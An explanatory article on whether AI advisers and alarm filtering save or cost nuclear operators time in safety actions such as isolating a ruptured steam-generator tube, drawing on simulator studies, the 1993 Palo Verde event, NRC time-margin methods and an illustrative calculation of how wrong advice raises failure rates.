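# Whether AI advice or alarm filtering slows operators in time-critical safety actions

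## Operators, alarms, procedures and the places where AI enters

A time-critical safety action is one that a person must finish within a set time to keep a plant or vehicle safe. Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, power grids and aircraft all rely on such actions. Automatic systems handle dangers that develop too fast for a person to think through, for example by shutting a reactor down within seconds. People must find out what has gone wrong and keep it from getting worse, usually within minutes or tens of minutes, and often while alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them.

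Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of that work. It can sort the alarms, propose a diagnosis, point to a written procedure or recommend which valve to close. Any of these may save time, but they may also slow the operator down, because there is one more thing to read and check, and the software may be wrong. Whether AI saves time overall depends a good deal on how operators already spend their time, which is easiest to see in a control room without AI.

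### A tube rupture, minute by minute

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to large vessels called steam generators. There it flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the separate water around them into steam, which drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water from the core leaks into the steam side. The operators must work out which steam generator has the broken tube and close that generator off before it overfills, which can force a relief valve open and release radioactivity outside.

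The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, supported an international study that recorded this event in detail. Fourteen crews of licensed operators handled a tube rupture in a research simulator in Halden, Norway, without knowing beforehand what would happen. Each crew had three members. The shift supervisor keeps the overview, calls short meetings and must be consulted before anyone omits a procedure step. The reactor operator reads out the emergency procedure. The assisting reactor operator carries out most of its actions and reports instrument readings. At the crews' own plant, a full shift also includes a turbine operator and at least three field operators, who work equipment by hand out in the plant.

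The event begins with an alarm, a signal that appears when a measured value crosses a preset limit. In the simulator, radiation alarms on the steam side came on within a second or two of the leak. Over the next few minutes, the pressure and level of the reactor's cooling water fell, pumps ran harder to replace the lost water, and the level in the damaged steam generator rose. The crews typically shut the reactor down by hand, or "tripped" it, one to three minutes after the first alarm.

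They then opened procedure E-0, which applies after any reactor trip. In E-0 the crew checks that the safety systems have started properly, then answers questions that distinguish one kind of accident from another. At step 19 the crew looks for radiation on the steam side and, if it finds any, moves to procedure E-3, which is for tube ruptures. Under E-3 the crew first closes every path by which steam can leave the damaged generator and stops feeding it water, then cools the reactor and lowers its pressure.

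The study's designers allowed 20 minutes from the rupture to the end of this isolation. They added up the times they expected of a trained crew: a few minutes before the trip, eight to ten to reach step 19, five to enter E-3 and isolate, and a few more for ordinary differences between crews. The limit therefore reflects normal crew speed, not the time available in the strict sense, which analysts derive from the plant's behaviour. The crews took between 10 and 21 minutes, with a median of 15, and one crew missed the limit. The logs of the fastest and slowest crews show where they differed.

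| Minutes and seconds after the first alarm | Fastest crew | Slowest crew |
|---|---|---|
| Someone names the tube rupture | 3:58 | 0:57 |
| Crew trips the reactor | 1:16 | 1:45 |
| Crew opens E-0 | 1:40 | 2:12 |
| Crew reaches step 19 | 7:38 | 13:07 |
| Crew moves to E-3 | 7:40 | 16:05 |
| Crew completes the isolation | 10:13 | 21:26 |

The slowest crew identified the rupture within a minute, three minutes before the fastest crew did. It was slower later, when working through E-0, changing procedure and carrying out the isolation. Two crews are far too few to establish a general rule, but their results suggest that a quick diagnosis may not bring quick action, because a crew that already knows the answer must normally still reach it through the approved procedures.

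In a harder version of the event, the researchers added a break in a main steam pipe, which tripped the reactor at once and caused valves to shut off the steam lines. They also disabled the remaining radiation readings on the steam side, so crews could find nothing at step 19. Crews took 20 to 45 minutes, and half exceeded the 25-minute limit. On average, they needed almost 21 minutes to get from the start of E-0 to E-3, compared with seven in the simple version, while the isolation took six minutes instead of five. Nearly all the added time went into recognising the event and finding the right procedure. If AI can save minutes in this event, it is most likely at that stage.

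### Procedures that work without a diagnosis

Operating procedures, the approved written steps for each situation, come in layers. An alarm response procedure lists what a single alarm means, what may have caused it, what to check and what to do. Abnormal operating procedures cover disturbances that the crew may be able to correct without a trip. Emergency operating procedures, such as E-0 and E-3, cover accidents.

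Operators also have to choose the right procedure. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, point out that large pressurised-water reactors have so many abnormal operating procedures that operators under time pressure can struggle to pick the right one, and that a late or wrong choice can let a disturbance grow into an emergency. Single-alarm procedures help least in an alarm flood, when more alarms arrive in a short period than an operator can read and act on, because nobody has time to open a procedure for each.

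When each type of accident has its own procedure, the crew must name the accident before following the matching steps. This works badly if they name the wrong one or if several things break together. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling it needed. US plants later rewrote their emergency procedures. According to NRC's *Task HF4*, a December 1982 requirement made each plant submit a package for the upgrade to the regulator, which began auditing the results in 1984. Much of the new material was symptom-based, meaning that it started from what the instruments showed, such as a falling water level, and led to actions that would restore the endangered function whatever the cause.

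Most plants keep both kinds, and a tube rupture on 14 March 1993 shows why. A tube broke at Unit 2 of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona and leaked about 910 litres a minute. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993), the operators suspected a tube rupture even before they tripped the reactor about ten minutes later, partly because a radiation monitor on the steam line was in alarm. That monitor was detecting nitrogen-16, a short-lived substance that a running reactor produces, and its alarm cleared soon after the trip. Meanwhile, an automatic signal had cut off another group of monitors. A monitor on the condenser exhaust had its alarm limit set too high and was out of calibration.

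When the operators came to the diagnostic question about radiation, no radiation alarm was on. The plant's diagnostic chart took account only of conditions at the moment of reading, not earlier alarms or trends. The operators had suspected a tube rupture from the start, but they twice failed to reach that diagnosis. They turned to the symptom-based functional recovery procedure, which led them to cool the reactor and lower its pressure so that the emergency pumps could restore the water level. The rules did not let them diagnose the event again until they had met all of that procedure's exit conditions. They isolated the damaged steam generator 2 hours and 53 minutes after the rupture.

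An NRC (1993) inspection team concluded that the plant had limited the release and that no threat to public health had occurred. The symptom-based procedure had served its purpose, but it did not close off the leak quickly. To do that, operators need to diagnose the event and use the procedure written for it.

The case also complicates judging AI by the written procedures. The crew was right to suspect a tube rupture at first, but the diagnostic chart was wrong. Software that kept track of past alarms might well have continued to show a rupture. Operators whose training stressed strict compliance with an approved procedure would then have had correct advice that contradicted it.

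### AI in the control loop

Cho and Lee, drawing on an NRC method for analysing human error, divide the operator's work into four stages: detecting that something is wrong, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. AI can enter at every stage. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) gives the clearest account of where. Bye, who works at the Norwegian institute IFE on the Halden research programme that ran the tube-rupture simulations, starts from the control loop, meaning all the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. The inner part of the loop is ordinary automation, such as a controller that holds the water level in a tank, and around it are the safety systems that shut the plant down. The operators close the loop by reading the displays and acting on the plant.

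AI can filter alarms before they reach the displays, so that the operator sees fewer of them. In a tube rupture, this might mean holding back the many alarms that follow any reactor trip so that the radiation alarm stands out. Bye observes that operators often read alarms as a pattern to get an overview of the plant, and he thinks even language models might help with this, in addition to the operators' own analysis. But filtering calls for care because it changes the pattern that experienced operators have learned to recognise.

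Later in the loop, an AI advisory system can offer a diagnosis ("tube rupture in steam generator 1"), a procedure ("go to E-3") or an action ("close this valve"), while the operator still decides and acts. Bye also includes procedure systems that carry out some steps themselves, and he draws one path that bypasses the control room, with AI running the plant and operators able to interrupt. He can imagine that for a reactor on the moon, but he expects human oversight to remain a requirement at normal industrial plants.

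Three technologies are involved, and they fail in different ways. Rule-based processing applies conditions engineers wrote in advance, for example to hide a low-flow alarm when someone has deliberately switched off the pump. A trained classifier learns from recorded or simulated disturbances to match a set of readings to one event on a fixed list. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions nobody foresaw in free-form sentences, but it can also make up an answer.

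Bye regards narrower machine-learning algorithms as close to ordinary software, because engineers can to some extent confirm that the same input gives the same output. He is much more wary of language models. He argues that 94 per cent accuracy may be enough in other fields, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. That standard is somewhat strict for an adviser, since human operators fall far short of it too. According to the NRC study, most methods for estimating human error would put the chance of failure in the simple tube-rupture tasks at about one in a thousand. An adviser can be less reliable than a shutdown system if the crew catches its mistakes soon enough, but Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

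Cho and Lee have built a prototype display meant to supply some of that insight. It shows the number and name of the abnormal operating procedure that best fits the AI's diagnosis. Operators can also call up rival diagnoses with confidence levels, the readings behind each one, and the time left before the reactor would trip. The display compares the plant's current values with the procedure's entry conditions and warns if a faulty instrument may be causing the symptoms. Reading this extra information takes time, and Cho and Lee did not measure whether operators act faster with the display.

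They acknowledge that using such diagnosis in a plant is difficult because models may behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, faulty instruments can cause wrong diagnoses, and simulated training data differ from the real plant. At Palo Verde, the inspectors found that the simulator exercises for a tube rupture always had at least one radiation monitor in alarm, and they considered that the operators had learned to expect one. A classifier trained on the same exercises could easily have learned the same pattern.

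Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A program built on physical models identifies the fault, and a language model only explains the result in plain words. An intermediate layer restricts what the language model can say. The developers say that this eliminates invented answers. Even if it does, a wrong diagnosis would still lead to a wrong explanation.

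### What plants use in late 2026

Most US nuclear plants have adopted AI, but for work with documents. *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported in October that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had the chance to adopt AI this year and most did. Staff use the products to search records, file regulatory paperwork and find out how someone solved a similar problem before. The magazine said the language models from the two main suppliers "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

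One of those products is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon launched across the fleet in August. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) lists two functions, answering questions from regulatory and industry guidance and searching reports of past operating experience. A troubleshooting assistant was still in development, with a pilot due before the end of the year. The company refers to "everyday operational use", and Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes the tool as helping plant operators with decisions and problem-solving, but in both accounts the help consists of finding information in documents.

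In Bye's terms, these tools are outside the control loop. Their users are mostly engineers, who have time to check an answer before anything in the plant changes. Bye warns that a tool can end up inside the loop without any change to its software. If a plant connected a search of past events to a system that advises the control room, the search would be inside the loop, and the plant would have to treat it like any other advisory system there.

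Suppliers are heading in that direction. In October 2026 Nuclearn, the other main supplier, agreed to work with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators for nuclear operators. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that GSE will add AI tools for instructors to its simulators, and that Nuclearn plans to use simulator data to develop, among other things, decision support for operators. In April the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, published the results of an exercise in which regulators, plant owners and developers worked through a mock safety case for AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants saw promise in earlier detection of deviations and named the difficulty of explaining the AI's output as a problem still to address.

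In September, Patel (2026) reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, for the first time in the United States. The experiment was on a university reactor, and it tested power control rather than advice to a crew in an accident.

Paper procedures are a more ordinary obstacle at many older plants. Kim, Ulrich and colleagues note in *Structured Digitization of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Procedures Using Large Language Models* that many procedures are still on paper, which limits their use in decision-support systems. Software cannot easily check its advice against a procedure it has no digital copy of.

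### Two questions for any such system

Anyone who wants to put alarm filtering or AI advice into a control room has to find out whether operators still act in time and whether what the AI shows agrees with the procedures they must follow.

The first is about time. The time required, from noticing the event to completing the action, has to stay below the time available, with some margin. In the simple tube rupture, the slowest crew overran its limit by less than a minute and a half. An adviser that saved two minutes would have kept that crew within the limit, and one that added two minutes would have pushed the next three crews close to the limit or over it.

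The second question is about content, and a good answer to either question does not guarantee a good answer to the other. A crew can act fast on advice that sends it to the wrong procedure. It can also receive correct advice that conflicts with the procedure page in front of it, as might have happened at Palo Verde, and then use up its reserve deciding which to believe.

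## The time budget for a safety action

Anyone who designs or changes a nuclear control room must decide which safety functions to automate and which to leave to people. An action that the safety analysis relies on a person to take, such as isolating a steam generator with a broken tube, is called a credited manual action, and the plant's owner must show that operators can do it in time. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), Chapter 18 of the Standard Review Plan that NRC staff follow when they examine applications, gives the US method for showing this in Attachment A. The method begins with an analysis on paper, called Phase 1, and continues with simulator tests and long-term monitoring.

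In Phase 1, the applicant works out how much time the plant allows, adds up the time the operators need, and shows that enough remains to recover from a mistake.

### Time available, time required and the margin

The physics of the plant determines the time available. Analysts calculate how the plant would behave if nobody acted, and find the point at which the action would come too late. For a filling vessel, they may only need to divide the remaining volume by the rate of inflow. Other events require long computer simulations of heat and water flow.

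The time required is how long operators need to complete the action. To estimate it, the applicant lists the sequence of steps, using the plant's emergency procedures if they exist and a task analysis if the plant is still being designed. The applicant then estimates the time for each step, such as acknowledging an alarm, selecting a procedure, checking that a valve is open or starting a pump, and must explain how diagnosis, communication, travel and working conditions affect the total. Estimates may come from operator interviews, records of past events, mock-ups of the controls, computer models of human behaviour or a panel of experts. The NRC warns that expert judgement is open to bias and wants applicants who rely on it to use a structured method.

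To keep the estimate from being too optimistic, the applicant must assume the smallest crew the plant's licence allows and, if the action needs more people, count the time to call them in. There must be enough time to work through every procedure that applies, including the symptom-based ones if the event is hard to diagnose. At Palo Verde in 1993, the crew's detour through such a procedure was one reason the isolation took almost three hours.

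The sequence must also rely only on alarms, displays and equipment that would be available and working during the event. To count time saved by an AI adviser, an applicant would presumably have to show that the adviser would still work during that event, despite any failed instruments or power supplies. Otherwise, the applicant would have to show that operators can complete the action in time without it.

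The gap between the two times must leave a margin for uncertainty. NRC does not prescribe a size, but it accepts a margin equal to the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. An error, whether an omission or a wrong action, is credible if operating experience and a human reliability analysis make it plausible. Suppose an action takes 13 minutes and 20 are available. If the credible error that takes longest to recover from is opening the wrong procedure, and the crew needs five minutes to notice and go back, the total is 18 minutes and the action passes. If recovery takes eight minutes, the total is 21 and the action fails.

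Following wrong advice is a plausible error in any control room with an AI adviser. The adviser might therefore shorten the time required but lengthen the margin. If correct advice saves two minutes, but crews need four minutes longer to recover from wrong advice than from any mistake they would make unaided, the applicant must budget two more minutes overall.

### When less than 30 minutes separate the two times

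NRC staff look more closely at complex situations and at actions with limited margin. As an example of limited margin, they give a difference of less than 30 minutes between the time available and the time required. An action that takes 40 minutes and has 60 available therefore gets the closer review, as does any action with less than 30 minutes available in total, however quick the operators are.

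Actions with little spare time get a closer review because a five-minute error in the estimate could use up almost all of a seven-minute margin, but would hardly matter with two hours to spare. For these actions, NRC also expects the applicant to check the estimate by at least two methods before the full simulator test. No amount of spare time exempts an action from evaluation, since even a slow action can fail if conditions are bad enough. Applicants who rely on AI to save a few minutes will nearly always face the closer review, because a few minutes make little difference when the margin is large.

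The 2016 text appears to be current. NRC's online list of revisions, *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, shows Revision 3 of December 2016 as the latest version of Chapter 18, although NRC last updated the list in March 2021. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), which is newer companion guidance on displays and alarms, still builds on the Standard Review Plan.

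Attachment A grew out of an appendix on a narrower problem, the failure of digital protection systems. NRC's *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014) records that commenters on the 2009 published draft of that appendix asked for more guidance on uncertainty in both times. The staff revised the text in response.

### Standard times and the controls behind them

An applicant can base some time estimates on ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society standard that has provided timing rules since the 1980s. The 1984 edition helped designers choose between operator action and automatic protection early in the design process. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from about 1991, the 1984 rules were simple and included conservative margins, and the society's working group later checked them against newer industry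 data.

In the older editions of the standard, the intervals are the minimum times that a plant's design must provide before the safety analysis may take credit for an operator's action. They are not predictions of how long operators take, and GlobalSpec's extract from the standard includes a warning against using them to set action times in procedures or training. A designer can use the intervals to rule out an action that leaves people too little time, but they are of little use for judging whether an adviser saves 90 seconds.

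NRC accepts the standard's way of breaking a task into parts but warns that the intervals were validated with analogue controls and may not be accurate elsewhere. Working at a computer screen differs from working at a panel of fixed switches and dials, and NRC's guidance on human reliability lists computerised displays among the things that add work for personnel. An AI adviser differs even more from the validation conditions, since nobody at an analogue panel had to read and judge a recommendation.

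The NRC's warning predates the current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), which has a new title and a wider scope. It covers methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time requirements of manual actions. It is therefore closer to Attachment A and puts more weight on demonstrating a plant's own times.

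Aviation has a similar problem with old reaction-time assumptions. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, trace a three-second reaction time in US flight-test guidance to a July 1968 circular. Crews then watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots, who don't expect one on an ordinary flight. Sherry and Bashatah argue that today's more reliable automation may have made the assumption obsolete, because pilots no longer watch it so closely. If they are right, a reaction-time standard can go out of date even though human reflexes have not changed.

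### Feasible is not the same as reliable

Attachment A refers applicants to NUREG-1852, an NRC report on fires, for an example of how to handle uncertainty. After a fire, operators may have to leave the control room and work valves or switches by hand, and smoke, locked doors or missing tools can delay them. The 2006 draft of the report, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, defines an action as feasible if operators can complete it within the time available, and as reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate, under the somewhat varying conditions that might occur in a real event. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

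The distinction matters for any demonstration of AI advice, because one smooth simulator run with a good crew and a correct recommendation shows only feasibility.

The fire may damage equipment sooner than the analysis assumed, and the operators may take longer than they did in the drill. To find suitable time margins, NRC convened an expert panel twice in 2004. For one test scenario, the panel started with a base time for each step and added time for the factors that could slow it down. This method is rougher than a statistical estimate, but it requires the experts to specify where they expect delays.

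The draft measures the time available from when the operators receive a cue, such as an alarm, rather than from when the event begins. Either convention works as long as the time required starts at the same point. If one time runs from the start of the event and the other from the alarm, the budget omits the minutes before the alarm.

### The chance of running out of time

A fixed margin gives a yes or no. Risk analysts want a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task, and for this NRC has developed a method called IDHEAS-ECA, which it published in 2022. The method separates two ways to fail. Operators may run out of time even though they make no mistake, with probability Pt, or they may make a mistake even though they have enough time, with probability Pc. The mistake can be in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating with another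 team. The action succeeds only if neither happens, so the total chance of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

If Pc is 1 per cent and Pt is 2.6 per cent, for instance, P is about 3.6 per cent.

Pt is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Since neither is known exactly, each has a probability distribution, and the method combines them as follows:

Pt = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt

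Here F(t) is the chance that operators finish within t minutes, and g(t) describes how likely the plant is to allow them t minutes. For each possible time available, the formula multiplies the chance that the operators would need longer by the likelihood of that time, then sums the results.

NRC's instructions for Pt assume that the crew works at a normal pace without complications. Pc accounts for errors caused by haste, with time pressure as one of 20 factors that can raise the chance of a mistake. An adviser that left the crew with less time could therefore raise both probabilities.

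IDHEAS-ECA also starts the clock at the cue. It calculates the time available for the response by taking the period from the start of the event until the action is no longer useful, then subtracting the delay until the cue has appeared and the operators have acknowledged it. Under this method, alarm filtering that holds back the decisive alarm for two minutes reduces the time available by two minutes, even though the operators respond no more slowly. A trial that times operators from the alarm would not measure this loss.

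NRC staff recommend a lognormal distribution for the time required. Its steep rise and long right tail suit the data, in which most crews finish near the middle and a few take much longer. If an analyst has only one estimate, the method's default is to treat it as the median and use a shape parameter of 0.28, which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory derived from recorded control-room actions. With this default, one crew in 20 takes more than 1.585 times the median. For example, if half the crews finish within 13 minutes, one in 20 needs more than about 20.6 minutes.

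The default, which is based on ordinary variation, may well be too narrow for short actions, where a few minutes matter most. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) reports preliminary results showing a large spread in the time crews need for control-room actions that take less than about 20 minutes. In one set of experiments, the time that one crew in 20 exceeds was as much as six times the median. Some of those crews had made mistakes, so the figure overstates how much error-free performance varies, but the default could still be much too narrow.

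In the NRC's worked example, the median time required is 20 minutes and the median time available is 30 minutes, with 95th percentiles of 24 and 35 minutes. If both times are lognormally distributed, the probability that the time required exceeds the time available (Pt) is about 0.26 per cent.

Time available is harder to describe. NRC allows a single value but notes that this makes Pt too low, while Chang regards fixed values as the interim solution until better guidance exists. Operators can change the time available, for example by reducing the flow of water into a steam generator that is filling up. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop in which six specialists discussed these estimates. They thought that time available had more sources of uncertainty than NRC acknowledges in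 its report, and called for a new study.

One of them also suggested skipping the distribution when operators clearly need more time than the plant allows, or clearly far less, and calculating it only for the cases in between.

### What AI adds to the budget and what it removes

An adviser changes individual entries in the time required, and some of them go up.

| Part of the work | Time AI may remove | Time AI may add |
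|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Searching a long list of alarms | Waiting for the software; looking for an alarm it has hidden |
| Diagnosing | Comparing readings with possible causes | Reading the diagnosis and checking it against the instruments |
| Deciding | Finding the right procedure | Resolving a disagreement between the advice, the procedure and the crew |
| Acting | Looking up which valve or pump to use | Undoing a wrong start and beginning again |

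NRC's method already covers most of the additions. It counts confirming indications, sorting out conflicting information, verifying a diagnosis and reaching agreement within the team as part of the time required. An applicant could therefore add AI to an existing task analysis without a new method, provided that the analysis includes checking the AI's answer. If the applicant removes the crew's diagnosis time and adds none for reading and checking that answer, the applicant is assuming that the crew will accept the answer without checking it.

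Chang explains that IDHEAS defines time required as the time to complete the action without cognitive errors. A crew that opens the wrong procedure and later returns to the right one has made such an error, so the minutes it loses do not belong in Pt. If an adviser recommends the wrong procedure, the time the crew spends checking and rejecting the advice counts as time required, but following the advice is an error that belongs in Pc.

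The analyst may then reduce Pc if the crew could still recover. The NRC sets four conditions for this: there is a way back to the point of failure, something alerts the crew to the error, at least one person is responsible for watching for it, and the alert comes early enough to leave time to correct the error. An AI adviser could make the third condition harder to meet in practice if the person who should be watching has come to rely on the same advice.

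An analyst who times only the crews that received correct advice, and keeps the value of Pc from before the AI was introduced, would count the AI's benefit but omit the harm from wrong starts.

### An illustrative example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real plant or product. The time available for an action averages 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of two minutes. The time crews need without AI averages 13 minutes, with a standard deviation of three. Both times are normally distributed and independent. The example includes every late finish, even those that follow a wrong start, so it covers more than Pt in NRC's strict sense.

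On average, the crew has seven minutes to spare. The standard deviation of the spare time is the square root of 2² + 3², or about 3.6 minutes. The crew runs out of time when the spare time is more than 1.94 standard deviations below average, which happens in about 2.6 per cent of cases.

If the crew has an AI adviser, it needs only 11 minutes on average when the advice is right. When the advice is wrong, the crew needs 20 minutes on average, because it follows the advice for a while, discovers the mistake and starts again. The standard deviation is three minutes in both cases, and the advice is right 95 per cent of the time.

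| Situation | Average time required (minutes) | Chance of finishing too late |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13 | 2.6% |
| AI, advice right | 11 | 0.6% |
| AI, advice wrong | 20 | 50% |
| AI, right in 95% of cases | 11.45 | 3.1% |

With the adviser, crews act more than 90 seconds faster on average but fail more often. About four fifths of their failures occur in the 5 per cent of cases where the advice is wrong. The adviser would have to be right in about 96 per cent of cases to avoid raising the failure rate.

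Average speed alone therefore cannot show whether AI helps, because by that measure this adviser would be a clear success. A trial would also have to report how many crews finished too late, and include enough cases of wrong advice to measure their effect. If the adviser is 95 per cent accurate, a trial of 20 runs would contain only one such case on average, unless the researchers deliberately added more.

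The difference between a 2.6 per cent chance of failure without AI and 3.1 per cent with it is small, though, and changes in the assumptions can reverse it. If crews caught a wrong start sooner and needed 16 minutes instead of 20, the chance of failure with AI would drop to 1.3 per cent, half of what it is without AI, and an accuracy of 84 per cent would be enough to match the failure rate without AI. In this example, helping crews notice bad advice four minutes earlier prevents more failures than raising the adviser's accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent, which would leave the chance of failure at 1.6 per cent.

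The time available matters too, in a less obvious way.

| Average time available (minutes) | Too late without AI | Too late with AI, 95% right | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 29% | 17% | 80% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 96% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 99.5% |

When time is very short, unaided crews often finish late, and an adviser that saves them two minutes lets many finish in time. Unaided crews almost never finish late when time is ample, so nearly all the failures with AI come from wrong advice. An adviser of the same quality therefore reduces the risk in the first row but multiplies it by about ten in the last, though the risk there is still small. Sherry and Bashatah propose that a procedure should run out of time in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. With 25 minutes available, the crew would meet that target only without AI.

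The spread of crew times can also reverse the result. Normal distributions keep the arithmetic simple, and NRC staff have used one, against a fixed limit of 60 seconds, to analyse a confined-space scenario. Suppose instead that the times required are lognormal with NRC's default shape of 0.28 and medians of 13, 11 and 20 minutes, and that the time available is lognormal with a median of 20 minutes and a shape of 0.1. Failures are then 7.4 per cent without AI and 4.6 per cent with it, and the break-even accuracy falls to about 89 per cent. Most of the change comes from the wider spread. Lognormal distributions with the original averages and standard deviations give 3.5 per cent without AI and 3.8 per cent with it, so the adviser still slightly increases failures.

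The example also assumes that unaided crews would have needed 13 minutes in the cases where the advice is wrong. This may understate the AI's benefit, because an event that misleads the software may mislead people too. In the Halden simulations, crews took far longer when a second fault masked the tube rupture. If unaided crews also needed 20 minutes in the one case in 20 where the adviser fails, they would finish late in 5 per cent of all cases, against 3.1 per cent with AI. An adviser's effect can thus depend as much on whether its mistakes occur in events that crews find easy or hard as on how many mistakes it makes.

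## How alarm filtering and consolidation work, and what they can hide

When an operator has to find one alarm among dozens, the search is part of the time required for the safety action. Alarm processing can shorten that search, but it can also make the search longer or futile if the software hides the alarm the operator needs.

### Why one fault sets off many alarms

Most alarms monitor a single measurement, such as a pressure, temperature or flow, and come on when it crosses a fixed limit. The parts of a plant depend on one another, so one fault can push many measurements across their limits. When a pump stops, its flow drops, the pressure downstream falls, a standby pump starts and the tank the first pump was filling begins to run low. Each change can raise its own alarm, and all of these alarms are correct even though they stem from one event.

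Past alarm design practices made this worse. According to NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000), a research report behind the regulator's later guidance, the designers of each subsystem chose its alarms separately, with no common rule for what needed an alarm. Many alarms also signal changes that require no action. And a plant that has just shut down crosses many limits that make sense only at full power, even if nothing else is wrong.

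At Three Mile Island in 1979, the important alarms came on among a great many unimportant ones. The NRC afterwards required US plants to review their control rooms in detail, including the alarm systems, and to correct the design faults they found.

Operators can have hours to respond to a problem and still miss it if alarms take up their time, as happened at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales in July 1994. A thunderstorm upset several units, and a vessel in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, gradually filled with liquid. A pipe beyond it broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded. Alarms had been coming in too fast for the operators to step back and see that liquid was entering one part of the plant and not leaving it.

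Nobody has established how many alarms are too many. The NRC cites work by Hollywell and Marshall in which operators preferred no more than 15 on-screen messages a minute and missed more as the rate rose. The NRC did not set a limit based on this finding, because the burden also depends on how predictable the alarms are and what else the operator is doing. A familiar burst of 30 alarms after a reactor trip may take less effort to handle than five alarms that do not seem to fit together.

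### Rules that engineers write in advance

The simplest processing filters raw sensor signals to reduce nuisance alarms, which have no importance for safety at that moment. The software may compare several sensors that measure the same thing and reject one that disagrees. It may raise an alarm only if a value stays over its limit. It may also keep the alarm on until the value has moved well back into the normal range, so that a reading hovering at the limit does not set it off repeatedly.

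Removing nuisance alarms reduces the number of messages and can also make operators more likely to respond to the alarms that remain. In laboratory experiments by Bliss and colleagues, which NRC reviews, most people responded to alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. They also ignored more alarms when their main task became more critical. But waiting for a value to settle before sounding an alarm also delays true alarms. Where that delay is unacceptable, NRC's current guidelines suggest alarms based on how fast a value is changing or on a prediction of when it will reach its limit.

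Redundancy removal filters out alarms that are true but repeat what another alarm shows. If the water in a steam generator rises past its "high" limit and then its "high-high" limit, the software drops the first alarm and keeps the second. This usually loses little information. But the interval between the two alarms shows how fast the water is rising, and an operator who sees only the second has to read that rate from a trend display. Crews also use repeated alarms to confirm that the first one was real.

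With plant-state rules, the software checks each alarm against what the plant is supposed to be doing. For example, low pressure at a pump's outlet matters only when the pump should be running, so the rule hides that alarm when the pump is out of service. Some systems also change the alarm limits as the plant moves from one state to another. These rules fail when the software misidentifies the plant's state, and one such mistake can hide a whole group of alarms. Operators can also misread a correct display if they do not realise that the limits have changed.

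Cause-and-consequence rules need a map of which faults lead to which alarms. In a Japanese system that NRC describes, if a pump trips, that alarm is red, the resulting low-pressure alarm is yellow, and the alarm for the automatic start of the standby pump is green, so the operator sees the cause first. But a consequence can have a second cause. If a pipe starts leaking just after the pump trips, the low pressure looks like the expected result of the trip, and the rule gives lower priority to the only sign of the leak.

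Software also cannot simply treat the earliest alarm as the cause. NRC notes that temperature and level measurements lag behind pressure and electrical ones, so the first alarm may not come from the first thing that went wrong.

The Halden researchers had a better method for disturbances that engineers know well, such as a turbine trip. Their system stores curves that bound how each measurement normally changes after the event, and it raises an alarm only if the measurement goes outside them. In the pump example, an alarm would still appear if pressure fell further or faster than a pump trip explains. The method depends on accurate curves, which someone has to work out for each event.

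Similar processing can report that an expected event did not happen, for instance that some control rods did not reach the bottom of the core after a reactor trip. This is easy to miss during a flood of alarms, because people are poor at noticing that an expected alarm is missing. The drawback, according to the NRC, is that software meant to relieve an overloaded operator then adds more messages.

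### Learned patterns and written summaries

Engineers can also write rules that recognise an event from the pattern of alarms it typically produces. A trained classifier uses learned patterns instead. It names an event based on the active alarms, often with their times and the plant's readings, and may also give a confidence level. This can work where nobody could write down all the rules. But a classifier with a fixed list of events may label an unlisted event as the nearest match, and the display may then group the alarms under the wrong name.

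Clustering software uses past records to find alarms that tend to occur together and groups them on the display, so it doesn't require a list of events. The groups don't show which alarm caused which, or whether the alarms share a cause this time. Two unrelated faults that happen together can end up in one group, and an event that has never happened before has no group of its own.

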